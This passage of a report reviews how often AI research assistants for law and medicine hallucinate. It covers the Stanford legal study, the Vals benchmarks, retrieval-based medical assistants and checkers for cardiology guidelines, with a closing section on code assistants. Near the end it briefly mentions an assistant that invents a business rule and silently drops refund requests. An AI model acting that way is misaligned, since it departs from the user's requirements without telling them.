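The grading was also strict on the ten questions that asked for a properly formatted citation, where an answer counted as wrong if the year was off by one or the court was missing. Excluding those questions changes no product's hallucination rate by more than one percentage point.

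### How length and the corpus change the ranking

Ask Practical Law AI ties for the fewest hallucinations per question but the most per full answer, because its small corpus left it unable to answer many questions fully. Practical Law contains articles about the law, not court opinions, so the assistant had little to retrieve when asked how one Supreme Court decision treated an earlier one. It gave incomplete answers to all 20 questions of that kind and to all ten that asked for the year of a decision.

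A lawyer could reasonably prefer an assistant that declines to answer when its corpus has no answer, but Ask Practical Law AI did not always decline when it should have. On the bar exam problems, it gave 15 full answers, nine of which contained hallucinations. One problem was whether a court should dismiss a wrongful death suit against an airline after a crash. The issue was negligence, but the assistant retrieved articles on motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases.

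Length pulls the ranking the other way, since Ask Practical Law AI's answers averaged only 175 words, against 219 for Lexis+ AI and 350 for Westlaw. If errors occurred independently and at a steady rate per word, a product with hallucination rate *r* and average length *L* would have had a rate of

1 − (1 − *r*)^(219/*L*)

at the length of a Lexis+ AI answer. Using the rates for full answers, this comes to about 30 percent for Westlaw, down from 44, and 54 percent for Ask Practical Law AI, up from 46. Lexis+ AI stays at 21. Errors don't really arrive at a steady rate per word, so these are rough figures. They do suggest that Westlaw's long answers account for more than half of its gap to Lexis+ AI, and that Ask Practical Law AI's short answers made it look better than it was.

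Lexis+ AI ties for best on the first of these measures and leads on the rest. Which Thomson Reuters product ranks second depends on whether a lawyer cares more about getting accurate answers or avoiding hallucinated ones, because Westlaw's assistant gave more than twice as many accurate answers as the other and nearly twice as many hallucinated ones.

### Three wrong answers

The first example concerns bankruptcy. A person who goes bankrupt can usually have most debts wiped out, but a creditor may ask the court to exclude a particular debt, for instance because the borrower got the money by fraud. Rule 4007 of the Federal Rules of Bankruptcy Procedure sets deadlines for such requests. If a deadline is *jurisdictional*, a court has no power to hear a late request; otherwise, it can hear one if the borrower fails to object in time.

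Westlaw's assistant stated that a paragraph in Rule 4007 makes these deadlines jurisdictional, but the rule contains no such paragraph. The claim is probably also legally wrong, since the Supreme Court held in *Kontrick v. Ryan* (2004) that a closely related deadline was not jurisdictional. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the assistant took the sentence from a 1996 bankruptcy court opinion it had retrieved, which is probably obsolete after *Kontrick*. A creditor's lawyer who believed the answer might abandon a late request that the court could still hear.

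In the second example, the assistant found the right case but stated the opposite of its *holding*, the point of law that the court decided. *Robers v. United States* (2014) was about a man who had obtained mortgages by fraud. The law required him to repay the banks' losses, less "any part of the property" they had got back. The banks had taken the houses that secured the loans. The Supreme Court decided that this did not count as getting back part of the property, because the property the banks had lost was money. Westlaw's assistant cited *Robers* as establishing that it did.

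Suppose a bank lends a fraudster $200,000, takes back a house worth $150,000, and sells it a year later for $120,000 after the market falls. Under *Robers* the fraudster owes $80,000, not the $50,000 he would owe under the assistant's version.

The third example, from Lexis+ AI, concerns car searches in California. In *Arturo D.*, the state's Supreme Court allowed police to search a car for identification papers without a warrant when the driver could not produce any. It later overturned that decision in *People v. Lopez*. Lexis+ AI described the *Arturo D.* rule as current law and cited *Lopez* in support. A defense lawyer who relied on this answer might fail to challenge an illegal search.

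The *Lopez* citation would pass a quick check, because the case exists and discusses the rule at length. A reader would have to read further into the opinion to learn that the court abolished the rule. Lexis+ AI made a similar mistake about Missouri law when it recited a statute against unauthorized camping on state land and cited the decision that had struck it down. Magesh and colleagues consider errors like these potentially more dangerous than invented cases, because they are harder to spot.

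The team published ten hallucinations by Westlaw's assistant, four of which state the opposite of what a court held. Another says that the Nebraska Supreme Court reversed the United States Supreme Court on a question of federal law, which no state court has the power to do. The team chose these examples to illustrate kinds of failure, so they don't show how common each kind is.

One answer published as an error in the Stanford test would no longer count as one because the law has changed. Ask Practical Law AI answered that people in the Fifth Circuit under a restraining order for domestic violence could be barred from buying a gun, but according to the article it cited, the circuit's court of appeals had struck down the federal ban on possessing one. In June 2024, after the test, the Supreme Court reversed that ruling and upheld the ban. Anyone who reuses the Stanford questions therefore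 has to check the answer key against current law.

### The dispute over which product to test

The first version of the study, released in May 2024, covered Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI but not Westlaw's assistant. *New Findings* (Price, 2024), a post on a library news site, reproduces Thomson Reuters's response. The company objected that the researchers had used Ask Practical Law AI to research cases and statutes, which was not its intended use, and said that Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research was the right tool for that work. It also argued that researchers should work with the industry to set their benchmarks and definitions.

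Thomson Reuters had a point about Ask Practical Law AI. A library of practice guides wouldn't be expected to show who wrote a trial court opinion in 1970, so the assistant's low score on such questions is little evidence of how well it serves lawyers who want a checklist for a merger. But Thomson Reuters had refused the team access to the Westlaw product, and it marketed Practical Law as a source of know-how across all major practice areas that would help lawyers give accurate answers quickly. The mismatch between the questions and the guides also explains the incomplete answers better than the 34 hallucinated ones, since an assistant can say when a question is outside its corpus.

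Thomson Reuters then gave the team access to the Westlaw assistant, which the company had called the right tool. *AI on Trial* (2024), a summary from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI, added the results on May 30 and reported a hallucination rate above 34 percent. The journal version gives 33 percent. The Westlaw assistant gave many more accurate answers than Ask Practical Law AI, but its hallucination rate was about twice as high.

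The company's second objection is harder to accept. Vendors know their products and can point out unfair questions, but a vendor that helps define "hallucination" could limit the term to invented cases. The three errors described above might then not count as hallucinations, except perhaps the invented paragraph in the bankruptcy rules.

Critics could also say that the questions were unrepresentative. Magesh and colleagues reply that they set out to test the marketing claim that retrieval had solved hallucination, not to estimate an average error rate. They also doubt that a stable average exists. Lawyers are still working out what to use these assistants for, and what they ask depends partly on how reliable they think the answers are. If vendors persuade them to trust an assistant with hard questions, they will ask more of them, and the average error rate will rise even though the product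 has not changed.

The results also give some direct evidence that trick questions were not the main cause of the errors. Questions with false premises accounted for only 12 of the 221 hallucinations across the four systems. On the 80 general questions, which the team considers typical of how these products are used, Lexis+ AI hallucinated 20 percent of the time and Westlaw's assistant 34 percent, both slightly above their overall rates.

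According to Magesh and colleagues, LexisNexis said when it released the second generation of Lexis+ AI that "our promise is not perfection" but that all linked citations were free of hallucinations. This claim is more careful than the company's earlier advertising, though the *Lopez* answer would still be consistent with it. Magesh and colleagues also mention a law professor who reported in 2024 that Lexis+ AI had cited cases decided in 2025, so even this narrower claim may not have been true at first.

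### The Vals reports of 2025

Vals, the testing company, published two reports on legal assistants in 2025. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study* (2025) lists the seven tasks in the February report:

- extracting data from documents
- answering questions about documents
- summarizing documents
- marking up changes to a contract
- analyzing transcripts
- building chronologies
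- searching EDGAR, the American database of company filings

The products were Thomson Reuters' CoCounsel, vLex's Vincent AI, Harvey's assistant and Vecflow's Oliver. LexisNexis withdrew Lexis+ AI from these parts of the study.

The user supplies the document for most of these tasks, so a product can score well without finding or interpreting any law. The February report is therefore poor evidence about legal research, which Vals left for a separate study in October.

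For the October report, six law firms and others contributed 200 questions of the kind they meet in everyday practice, along with reference answers. Vals put them to ChatGPT and to three specialized products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, in July 2025. It calculated each score as

0.5 × accuracy + 0.4 × authoritativeness + 0.1 × appropriateness,

with each part expressed as a percentage of the available points. *Authoritativeness* measures whether the answer cites valid and relevant sources, including those in the reference answer. *Appropriateness* measures whether a lawyer could send the answer to a colleague or client as it stands.

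Under this formula, a correct and well-written answer with worthless citations scores 60 percent. Magesh and colleagues would have called that answer a hallucination because its sources do not support it.

All four products scored between 74 and 78 percent. Lawyers with research experience, supplied by a law firm, scored 69 percent on the same questions. They answered within two weeks and could use any tools except generative AI.

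ChatGPT was about as accurate as the three legal products, scoring 80 percent against their average of 80. This is consistent with the Stanford finding that retrieval helps, because GPT-4 had no documents in the Stanford test, whereas ChatGPT could search the web in this one, and much American law is freely available online. The legal products scored an average of 6 points higher on authoritativeness, which adds only 2.4 points to the overall score, and they lost that advantage on questions that required the latest information. Vals notes that legal products often search only their own databases, while ChatGPT can read newly published pages on the open web.

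One question asked how many states require hospitals to use a uniform application for financial assistance. Three states had such laws, but Colorado's had just lapsed when the test took place. ChatGPT correctly named the two states whose laws were still in force, but cited an article instead of the statutes. None of the legal products mentioned Colorado. The lawyers scored 55 percent.

These accuracy scores can't be converted into hallucination rates, because an answer with minor errors or omissions could still earn two of the three points for accuracy. An average of 80 percent could mean that four in five answers were perfect and the rest earned no points, or that two in five were perfect and the rest had minor flaws. Comparing an 80 percent accuracy score in 2025 with a 33 percent hallucination rate in 2024 therefore doesn't show whether the products have improved.

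The products beat the lawyers on 150 of the questions, by an average of 31 points, but the lawyers got fewer zeros. Vals thinks the lawyers lost points because their short answers left out parts of the reference answer. When asked whether the Federal Trade Commission has jurisdiction over nonprofits, the lawyers gave the basic definition from the statute and one case, without explaining the exceptions, and scored 18 percent. The products explained the exceptions and scored between 80 and 100 percent.

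The lawyers did better than the products when a question depended on knowing how people in the field talk. One question asked what remedies California law offers if a "sponsor" sells through an unlicensed "broker". The lawyers recognized this as a question about securities and got full marks. The products scored between 3 and 80 percent, in some cases because they mistook it for a question about real estate.

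Most of the products also did worse on the 14 questions that involved the law of more than one jurisdiction. Scores on these questions were on average 14 points lower than on the others, although ChatGPT's did not fall. Fourteen questions are too few to show that ChatGPT is better at such work. The overall drop is consistent with the Stanford study, in which questions specific to a place or time produced somewhat more hallucinations than general ones.

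The October report contains no results for the companies that dominate the market, Thomson Reuters (Westlaw) and LexisNexis (Lexis). According to LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025), neither company opted in or gave a reason. vLex agreed to take part but withdrew Vincent AI before publication, saying that the study was not designed for enterprise tools. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part but did not want its results made public. A vendor could have good reasons to stay out or withhold its results, since the test used single questions with no follow-up and none of the products' special workflows.

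### What can be said about the products of 2026?

Thomson Reuters' *AI legal research comparison for small law firms* compares the company's current assistant, CoCounsel Legal, to Lexis+ with Protégé, general-purpose models and Clio Work, from the company that bought vLex in 2025. Neither the Stanford study nor the October report measured the error rate of CoCounsel Legal or Lexis+ with Protégé, so the 2024 figures of 17 and 33 percent can't be assumed to apply to them. The newer systems search repeatedly and use newer models, which could reduce the errors that come from a single bad search. It is less clear how much this helps when an assistant finds the right case but states the opposite of its holding.

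In a July post, Thomson Reuters (2026) reports that language models with access to its products Westlaw and Practical Law gave more complete and better-sourced answers than leading models with free access to the web. This agrees in direction with Vals's finding on authoritativeness. But the test had only 53 questions, about a quarter as many as either of the earlier research tests, and the company's own experts wrote them. The models also ran in an in-house setup, which may differ from the product customers buy.

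The company used language models to score each answer's completeness against a list of required elements written by experts. For factuality, the models extracted the claims in each answer and checked them against the cited sources. This check should catch the *Robers* error if the grader reads the opinion correctly. It would probably not catch an answer that relies on an overruled case, which is one of the weaknesses that led Magesh and colleagues to grade by hand.

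Access to a good legal database probably improves citations, but retrieval by itself did not eliminate hallucinations in 2024. Neither the older independent tests nor the vendor's own figures show how often CoCounsel Legal or Lexis+ with Protégé gets the law wrong today.

Law firms can run their own tests, but this is difficult. Stanford HAI reports that Paul Weiss, one of the richest American firms, spent nearly a year and a half trying out an assistant without developing hard metrics, because checking the answers took so much work that any gain in efficiency was hard to measure. Paul Weiss was later among the firms that helped Vals write its questions.

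## How reliable are medical assistants that cite the literature?

Medical assistants, like legal ones, can cite a real article that doesn't support their answer. Medical researchers have found that retrieval greatly reduces the number of invented references. It also made the answers much better in some tests, but slightly worse in others.

Most of these researchers built their own assistants, so their results are better evidence about retrieval as a method than about any product a hospital can buy.

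### The first case studies

Cyril Zakka and colleagues at Stanford built one of the earliest medical assistants with retrieval, which they describe in *Almanac*. The assistant searched a curated collection of medical sources for guidelines and treatment recommendations. The team thought existing question sets tested reading comprehension and recall but not the situations doctors face, so they wrote their own set, ClinicalQA, with open-ended questions on subjects from treatment guidelines to clinical calculations.

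In the preprint on Almanac, five physicians graded answers to 130 questions and found that factuality improved by an average of 18 percent. The 2024 journal version used 314 questions from nine specialties. Eight board-certified clinicians and two other health care practitioners compared Almanac with ChatGPT-4, Bing and Bard. Almanac did significantly better on factuality, completeness, user preference and resistance to misleading prompts.

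The same team designed the assistant and wrote the questions, which can favor a system even when nobody intends it to. Zakka also now has a commercial interest in the method. HIT Consultant (2026) reports that he founded Almanac Health, which offers clinical decision support built on retrieval.

Gilson, Ai and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Large Language Models with Domain-specific Retrieval Augment Generation*, tested an assistant on 100 questions that patients had asked about their eyes on a public forum run by the American Academy of Ophthalmology. The assistant's corpus contained 66,269 abstracts from ophthalmology journals, 24 practice guidelines, and 1,494 articles from EyeWiki, an encyclopedia written by eye doctors. GPT-3.5 answered each question once without retrieved documents and once with the ten most relevant documents from the corpus, and had to give references both times.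 The researchers then checked up to three references per answer.

| | Without retrieval | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 52 (21%) | 151 (55%) |
| Real, with minor errors | 86 (34%) | 74 (27%) |
| Invented | 114 (45%) | 52 (19%) |
| Total | 252 | 277 |

Even when given ten real documents, GPT-3.5 took only 173 of its 277 references from them. The other 104 must have come from the model's memory, and they include all 52 invented references, since the corpus contains only real documents. The model therefore invented half of the references it cited from memory, about the same share as without retrieval, so the improvement came from citing from memory less often.

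One patient whose doctors suspected glaucoma asked whether she could have LASIK, a laser operation to correct eyesight. Without retrieval, GPT-3.5 advised against it and cited a nonexistent study in which LASIK supposedly raised eye pressure for up to six months. With retrieval, the model correctly answered that surgery might be possible, explained the risks, and cited two real documents.

Ten raters (six medical students, three residents and one attending physician) then scored the answers to 30 of the questions from 1 to 5, without knowing which answers had used retrieval. With retrieval, the average score for supporting evidence rose from 1.86 to 2.48, which is still poor. Accuracy fell from 3.52 to 3.23, which is unlikely to be due to chance. Completeness also fell slightly, but that drop could easily be due to chance.

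Gilson and colleagues blame the loss of accuracy on irrelevant documents. Most of the loss came from questions about cataracts, where the score fell by half a point. Accuracy on questions about the retina rose a little. With only ten questions on each topic, a few bad searches could account for the difference.

### A comparison run by a vendor

OpenEvidence is an assistant for doctors that searches journal articles and drug labels. *Answering real-world clinical questions using large language model based systems* (Low, Jackson and colleagues, 2024) compared it with three general models and with ChatRWD, which runs a new study on the health records of 63 million American patients instead of looking for a published one. ChatRWD's language model turns a doctor's question into a comparison between two groups of patients, other software does the statistics, and the model summarizes the result.

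Nine physicians graded each system's answers to 50 questions, such as whether patients with Crohn's disease go to the hospital less often on one drug than on another. The table gives the majority verdicts. An answer counted as "actionable" if it was good enough to justify or change what the physician would do.

| | Relevant and backed by evidence | Actionable | Citations that could not be found |
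|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4 | 10% | 4% | 26% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 10% | 4% | 46% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2% | 2% | 47% |
| OpenEvidence | 24% | 30% | 0% |
| ChatRWD | 58% | 44% | gives none |

OpenEvidence cited about four sources per answer, all of them real, but few of its answers were fully relevant and well supported. The physicians found 62 percent of the answers only partly relevant or only partly supported, for example because no article matched the question exactly.

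ChatRWD can't invent an article, but it can set up a study that answers the wrong question. Reviewers found mistakes in the study setup in 45 percent of its answers, and major mistakes in 19 percent. In one case, its list of migraine medicines included antibiotics. Even if the statistics in such a case were correct, they would not describe migraine patients on migraine drugs.

Atropos Health makes ChatRWD and employs many of the study's authors, and another author sits on its board. Low and colleagues disclose these ties and that they consulted OpenEvidence, which gave technical support. The nine physicians had no interests to disclose, but an Atropos employee trained them. They could also tell from the format which system had written each answer.

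The choice of questions matters more. The team included only questions that ChatRWD could potentially answer, which meant comparisons between treatments. It left out questions about dose, duration and route of treatment, which doctors ask all the time. It also judged 23 of the 50 questions to be new, in the sense that a search found no obvious published match. An assistant that relies on published studies can do little with those questions, and OpenEvidence gave actionable answers to only two of them, compared with 12 for ChatRWD. On the other 27, OpenEvidence was ahead, with 13 actionable answers to ChatRWD's 10. So the overall ranking depends on how many new questions the test contains. (The published list also includes one question twice.)

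The low scores of the general models are out of date for a different reason. The models tested answered without searching the literature, but doctors can now use general models that search the web. The physicians' distrust was reasonable at the time, and two of them wrote that advice from the general models could be fatal.

### Following an answer from search to finished text

These early studies could show that answers got better or worse, but not which step caused the change. Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, had 18 medical experts grade every step. The experts made 80,502 judgments on 800 answers, which GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama 3.1 gave to 200 questions, each with and without retrieval. Half of the questions came from real patients, and the other half were long case descriptions in the style of the American medical licensing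 exam.

For each question, the software retrieved 16 passages from a corpus of PubMed articles, Wikipedia, clinical guidelines, textbooks and StatPearls, a medical reference work. The experts had a list of points that a good answer must contain, and they called a passage relevant if it supported at least part of one point.

Only 22 percent of the passages were relevant, or about 3.5 of the 16. For 31 percent of the questions, no passages were relevant. Together, the passages covered only a third of the required points. The search did worse on the exam-style cases, where 15 percent of passages were relevant, than on patients' questions, where 28 percent were. A case description contains a patient's age, history and many symptoms, so a search can easily match the wrong detail.

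This definition of relevance is strict, since a passage that supports a useful but optional point could still count as irrelevant. But when a search misses two thirds of the essential points, the model has to supply them from memory.

The next step was selection. The table shows what the models cited in an average answer.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant retrieved passages | 1.8 | 1.2 |
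| Irrelevant retrieved passages | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| Sources from the model's memory | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| Total | 4.9 | 4.5 |

GPT-4o and Llama both cited more irrelevant passages than relevant ones. GPT-4o used about half of the relevant passages it received, and Llama used little more than a quarter. When the models cited from memory, the experts could not verify 13 percent of GPT-4o's sources and 77 percent of Llama's, many of which had made-up titles, authors or journals.

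The answers got slightly worse with retrieval on every measure:

| Change with retrieval, in percentage points | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with no factual error | −6.0 | −1.0 |
| Individual statements that are true | −1.6 | −1.9 |
| Answers that contain every required point | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Required points covered | −0.4 | −5.4 |

GPT-4o gave 136 out of 200 answers without a factual error when it worked from memory, and 124 out of 200 when it used retrieval. The difference could be partly chance, and the experts agreed only moderately about which statements were true. Still, retrieval clearly did not produce the large improvement that many people expected.

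The answers averaged about 20 statements each, so although about 96 percent of GPT-4o's statements were true, more than a third of its answers contained an error.

Kim and colleagues also grouped the required points by whether the search found a supporting passage and whether the model cited it. When GPT-4o cited a supporting passage, it covered 71.7 percent of the points, compared with 68.2 percent of the same points without retrieval. When the search found nothing on a point, coverage fell from 64.2 percent without retrieval to 62.1 percent with it. Llama's coverage rose by 6.4 percentage points in the first case and fell by 6.5 in the second. Retrieval therefore helped when the search found the right passage and the model used it, but in this test that happened too rarely to make up for the losses elsewhere.

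The team then tried two fixes. A filter trained on the experts' judgments removed irrelevant passages before they reached the model. The software also ran a second search, using the model's first answer as the query. A first answer often names the disease, which a patient's list of symptoms may not.

The two repairs helped consistently only when used together. Llama's score on MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, rose from 52.8 percent without retrieval to 64.8 percent with both repairs. On the harder MedXpertQA, it rose from 13.6 to 21.8 percent. GPT-4o gained 3.4 and 6.6 points on these two tests, but nothing on three others where it already scored well. These are the best results from six settings for the number of passages, so they probably overstate the gains somewhat. The tests were also multiple-choice, so they don't measure how much the repairs would improve the long answers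 that the experts had graded.

Sultana, Moosa and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Study of Retrieval Pipeline Design for Retrieval-Augmented Medical Question Answering*, used a different kind of rewriting, in which a model reduced each case description to a short textbook-style query before the search. For example, a long story about a seven-year-old boy whose asthma gets worse in his mother's garden became "allergic asthma pollen exposure Th2 IL-4 IgE class switching mediator". With this step and a second ranking of the results, a small medical model improved from 55.5 to 60.5 percent on exam questions. But the same model scored 59.7 percent without any documents when the researchers told it to reason step by step. Some of the gain from retrieval may therefore be possible without it, although the reasoning took over 30 times as long as a direct answer.

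Retrieval can help much more when the corpus is narrow and the model is unlikely to know its contents. *Evaluating Retrieval Augmented Generation-enhanced Large Language Models for Question Answering* reports a test on German guidelines for strokes and other diseases of the brain's blood vessels, in which GPT-4o-mini answered 20.0 percent of questions correctly from memory and 57.6 percent with retrieval. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the models tested, reached 70.6 percent. Wrong answers most often occurred because the search failed to find the right part of the guideline.

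### Do the cited articles support the claims?

Researchers use model graders to check citations in large numbers. In *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024) built an automated system, SourceCheckup, and ran it on more than 40,000 pairs of statements and sources. The pairs came from five leading models' answers to 1,200 medical questions.

SourceCheckup used GPT-4 as its grader, which agreed with a panel of doctors 88 percent of the time. That is good enough to detect large differences between models. But if the grader gets even one judgment in ten wrong, it can't reliably rank two models whose citations are almost equally good.

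Jin and colleagues used their own small grader, Med-V1, to compare GPT-4o with GPT-5. They asked both models the same 40 medical questions under seven sets of citation instructions. In five sets, they requested references in a standard style, such as AMA, used in medical journals, or APA, used in psychology. In the other two, they requested only an identifying number, either a DOI, which publishers assign, or a PMID, an article's number in the PubMed index.

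When the models were told to use one of three medical citation styles, the software could match between 61 and 83 percent of their references to a PubMed article. With APA or MLA, a style from the humanities, it could match only 45 to 50 percent. Most of the DOIs matched nothing. The medical styles may have produced more matches because the medical articles the models saw in training usually have reference lists in those styles.

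According to the grader, 96 percent of the articles GPT-4o cited by PMID and 86 percent of GPT-5's failed to support the claim. All the PMIDs matched an article, but a made-up number of about the right size usually will, because PubMed numbers its articles in sequence. For example, GPT-5 made a claim about emollients (creams for dry skin) and gave the PMID of an article about imaging in keyhole surgery.

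Even in the five standard styles, the articles that could be matched often failed to support the claim. The failure rate was 43 to 56 percent for GPT-4o and 45 to 53 percent for GPT-5. If we combine the best matching rate with the lowest failure rate, we get

0.83 × (1 − 0.43) ≈ 0.47.

Fewer than half of the references were real and supported the claims they were cited for, even on the most favorable figures. GPT-5, the newer model, did no better than GPT-4o on this measure. It made many more claims, so its answers contained more supported claims (up to 8.3 on average, against 3.2 for GPT-4o) and more unsupported ones.

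The true failure rate may be lower, since Med-V1 read only titles and abstracts. The models also had to cite from memory. Retrieval would solve most of the matching problem, as it did for OpenEvidence in the test by Low and colleagues. But GPT-4o tended to cite irrelevant passages in the study by Kim and colleagues, which suggests that retrieval solves much less of the support problem.

### A worked case from cardiology

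Clinical guidelines make errors easier to define than the open literature does. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, 2026) used four European Society of Cardiology guidelines published between 2021 and 2025. These contain many exact numbers and grade each recommendation by strength. For instance, "Class I" means doctors should give a treatment, and "Class IIa" means they should consider it.

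The team wrote 160 questions with the help of a language model, and a practicing internist reviewed them all. Most described a patient from a published case report and asked how the guideline applied. GPT-5.4 answered from memory, three times per question. Software then split each answer into separate claims, retrieved the five most relevant pieces of the guideline for each claim, and had a cheaper model, GPT-4.1-mini, judge whether the claim contradicted them. GPT-5.4 rewrote any claim judged to contradict the guideline, for up to three rounds. The team ran this check on every answer with each of four versions of the search, which gave 1,920 final answers.

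The checker flagged 606 claims in its first pass. The researchers reviewed every one, and the internist confirmed the ones they considered false. Only 284, or 47 percent, contradicted the guideline. The checker was wrong about another 235, which agreed with the guideline. The rest followed an older version of a guideline or were correct according to another source.

Many of the 284 were repeats of the same error. The researchers counted 59 different errors, spread over 39 of the 160 questions:

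| Kind of error | Number |
|---|---|
| Wrong number, such as a threshold or dose | 25 |
| Recommendation too strong, too weak or reversed | 14 |
| Wrong class or level of evidence | 8 |
| Applied to the wrong group of patients | 6 |
| Cited a part of the guideline that does not contain the claim | 6 |

Most of these errors are close to the correct answer. A cardiologist would notice an invented drug immediately, but she might miss a threshold that is off by a few units unless she had the table open.

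The paper reports that 32 of the 1,920 answers, or 1.7 percent, still contained a real error after the rewriting. It describes this as a roughly tenfold reduction, but that figure compares 284 false claims before the rewriting with 32 answers after it. The final answers still contained 49 false claims, so the number of false claims fell by a factor of about six.

The 1.7 percent also covers only errors the checker was still flagging at the end. To estimate how many it had missed, the internist reviewed 100 claims that the checker had accepted, without seeing its verdicts, and found five wrong. One gave a threshold for a rapid heart rhythm as 175 beats per minute instead of 170, and another reported a Class IIa recommendation as Class I. Masimov and colleagues adjusted for how they had chosen the sample and estimate that 3.2 percent of all accepted claims were wrong.

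That is a small share of claims but a large share of answers. The checker accepted 14,274 claims, or about 7.4 per answer. If errors were independent, the share of answers with at least one undetected error would be

1 − (1 − 0.032)^7.4 ≈ 0.21.

About one answer in five would then contain an error that the checker had missed, compared with the headline figure of 1.7 percent. This estimate is very rough because it rests on five errors and one internist. With the reported confidence interval for the error rate, the estimate ranges from 5 to 40 percent of answers.

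Rewriting also caused some errors. Of the 49 false claims left at the end, 17 were new errors that GPT-5.4 introduced during rewriting, often by changing a correct claim that the checker had rejected. Results also varied between runs. A single run caught 36 to 41 percent of the 59 known errors, while three runs together caught 71 to 80 percent.

A better checker would help with both problems. *VerifAI* (Košprdić, Ljajić and colleagues, 2026) describes a PubMed assistant that also checks its claims after writing them, but with a small model trained to compare a claim with a source. The paper reports that this small model did better than GPT-4 on a standard test of health claims. In the cardiology study, GPT-5.4, used as a second checker, rejected three of the five errors that the first checker had accepted. Doctors could use such disagreements to decide which claims to look up first.

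### Tests of products on the market

OpenEvidence and UpToDate are two of the best-known names in this market. Doctors have used UpToDate as a reference work for decades, and its assistant is called UpToDate Expert AI. Vishwanath and colleagues compared both assistants with general models. CED Clinic, a medical practice, summarized the *Nature Medicine* version of the study in *General Purpose AI Models Beat Clinical AI Tools in Medical Study*. According to that summary, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 beat both medical products on every evaluation.

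This result would embarrass companies that charge for specialized medical knowledge or build their reputation on it. It is plausible, because Kim and colleagues found that retrieval did not improve a strong model's performance on exams it could already pass. A specialized product may also run on an older or cheaper model than the newest general one, and a better corpus can't always make up for that.

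Critics object to the choice of tests. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) lists the comparison next to a paper titled *Limited benchmarks constrain the conclusions of a general-purpose versus clinical AI comparison*. Doctors use OpenEvidence to find and check sources, and an assistant could be very good at that without being the best at answering benchmark questions.

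The objection is harder for OpenEvidence to make because the company has used exam results in its publicity. In 2023 it announced that its AI was the first to score above 90 percent on the United States Medical Licensing Examination. If that score was a reason to trust the product, a general model's higher score is a reason to trust that model too.

A test with more realistic questions produced a different ranking. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), experts evaluated answers to questions that came up during patient care, and OpenEvidence ranked first on every aspect they judged. The researchers used a statistical model for paired comparisons, which gives each system a "worth" *w*. Leaving ties aside, the chance that experts prefer system A to system B is

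*w*(A) ÷ (*w*(A) + *w*(B)).

The top system has a worth of 1, so it would beat a system with a worth of 0.4 in 1 ÷ (1 + 0.4), or about 71 percent, of the comparisons that had a winner.

The two studies don't necessarily contradict each other, because a product can do worse on benchmarks and still give answers that experts prefer when the question comes from a real clinic. But a ranking doesn't measure how often the preferred answers are wrong. Experts could prefer one answer to another in every case even if both contained dangerous mistakes.

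### Harmful advice and missing advice

*First, do NOHARM* addresses this more directly by examining how often an assistant's recommendations could cause harm, and how severe it could be. Its cases are electronic consultations, in which a doctor writes to a specialist for advice about a patient. The researchers also compared the assistants with doctors who were not specialists in the relevant field, some of whom had AI help, and tested whether several AI systems working together were safer than one.

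The study found potentially severe harm in up to 24.6 percent of cases. That figure is a maximum, so applying it to any particular product would be a mistake. It also measures the harm that could result if someone followed the advice. A doctor may notice bad advice in time but is less likely to notice an omission, and most of the severe errors were omissions.

*IatroBench* found a similar pattern in six general models. Their average scores for harm by omission ranged from 0.79 to 2.28, while four of the six scored below 0.5 for harm from what they said. A model's rank could differ greatly between the two measures. Mistral Large had the highest score for harmful statements, 0.61, but it scored better on harmful omissions (0.86) than GPT-5.2, which made far fewer harmful statements. Llama 4 Maverick did badly on both measures, scoring 2 or more for omission on 98 percent of its answers.

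A model grader gave these scores, and none of the six systems was a specialized medical assistant with its own corpus. In the study by Kim and colleagues, retrieval slightly lowered the share of required points that the answers covered, although it might reduce omissions by supplying a warning that the model would otherwise leave out.

Patients who ask a chatbot directly have less protection from its errors than doctors do. *No-Harm-Jury* cites a physician-led evaluation in which 5 to 13 percent of chatbots' answers to real patients' questions were unsafe.

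### Why exam scores may not predict safety

A model can score well on medical exams and still make frequent factual errors in free-text answers. In tests by Kim and colleagues, GPT-4o without retrieval scored 92 percent on MedQA, a set of licensing exam questions. When it wrote full answers to the study's 200 questions, only 68 percent were free of factual errors. The two sets of questions differ, so the gap is only a rough measure, but a hospital that saw only the MedQA score would expect far fewer mistakes than its doctors would find.

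One reason is that an exam lists the correct answer among several options, so the model only has to recognize it, whereas a doctor's question comes with no options. Exam writers also choose which facts about the patient to include and make sure they are sufficient. In a clinic, the doctor may leave out a kidney problem because she doesn't realize it matters, and a good assistant would have to ask about it.

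Standard medical tests also contain too few of the kinds of questions patients ask, according to research cited in *No-Harm-Jury*. Licensing exams mostly cover settled knowledge, while assistants are supposed to be most useful for recently changed guidelines. The cardiology study used recent guidelines because a model may have learned an earlier version in training.

Multiple-choice scoring is also a problem because it gives no credit for a citation that a doctor can check and no penalty for an invented one. It treats all wrong answers alike and doesn't measure omissions. A model gets full marks for picking the right blood thinner from a list, but an assistant that recommends the same drug to a doctor without mentioning that a patient with failing kidneys may need a lower dose could cause a serious bleed.

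## What goes wrong with assistants for programmers?

A programmer can check an assistant's code by running it, whereas a lawyer can't check a brief's citations that way. If the code calls a function that doesn't exist, the program usually stops with an error message that points to the line. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) gives the example of a call to an invented compression function, which any realistic test would catch at once.

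However, a run only tests the lines it reaches. A bad call in the part of a program that handles failed payments may go unnoticed until a payment fails. Code can also run without errors and still do the wrong thing. In another example from the same paper, an assistant invents a business rule and silently drops duplicate refund requests. *Beyond Functional Correctness* (2024), which sorted hallucinations in generated code by hand, found that conflicts with the user's requirements were particularly common.

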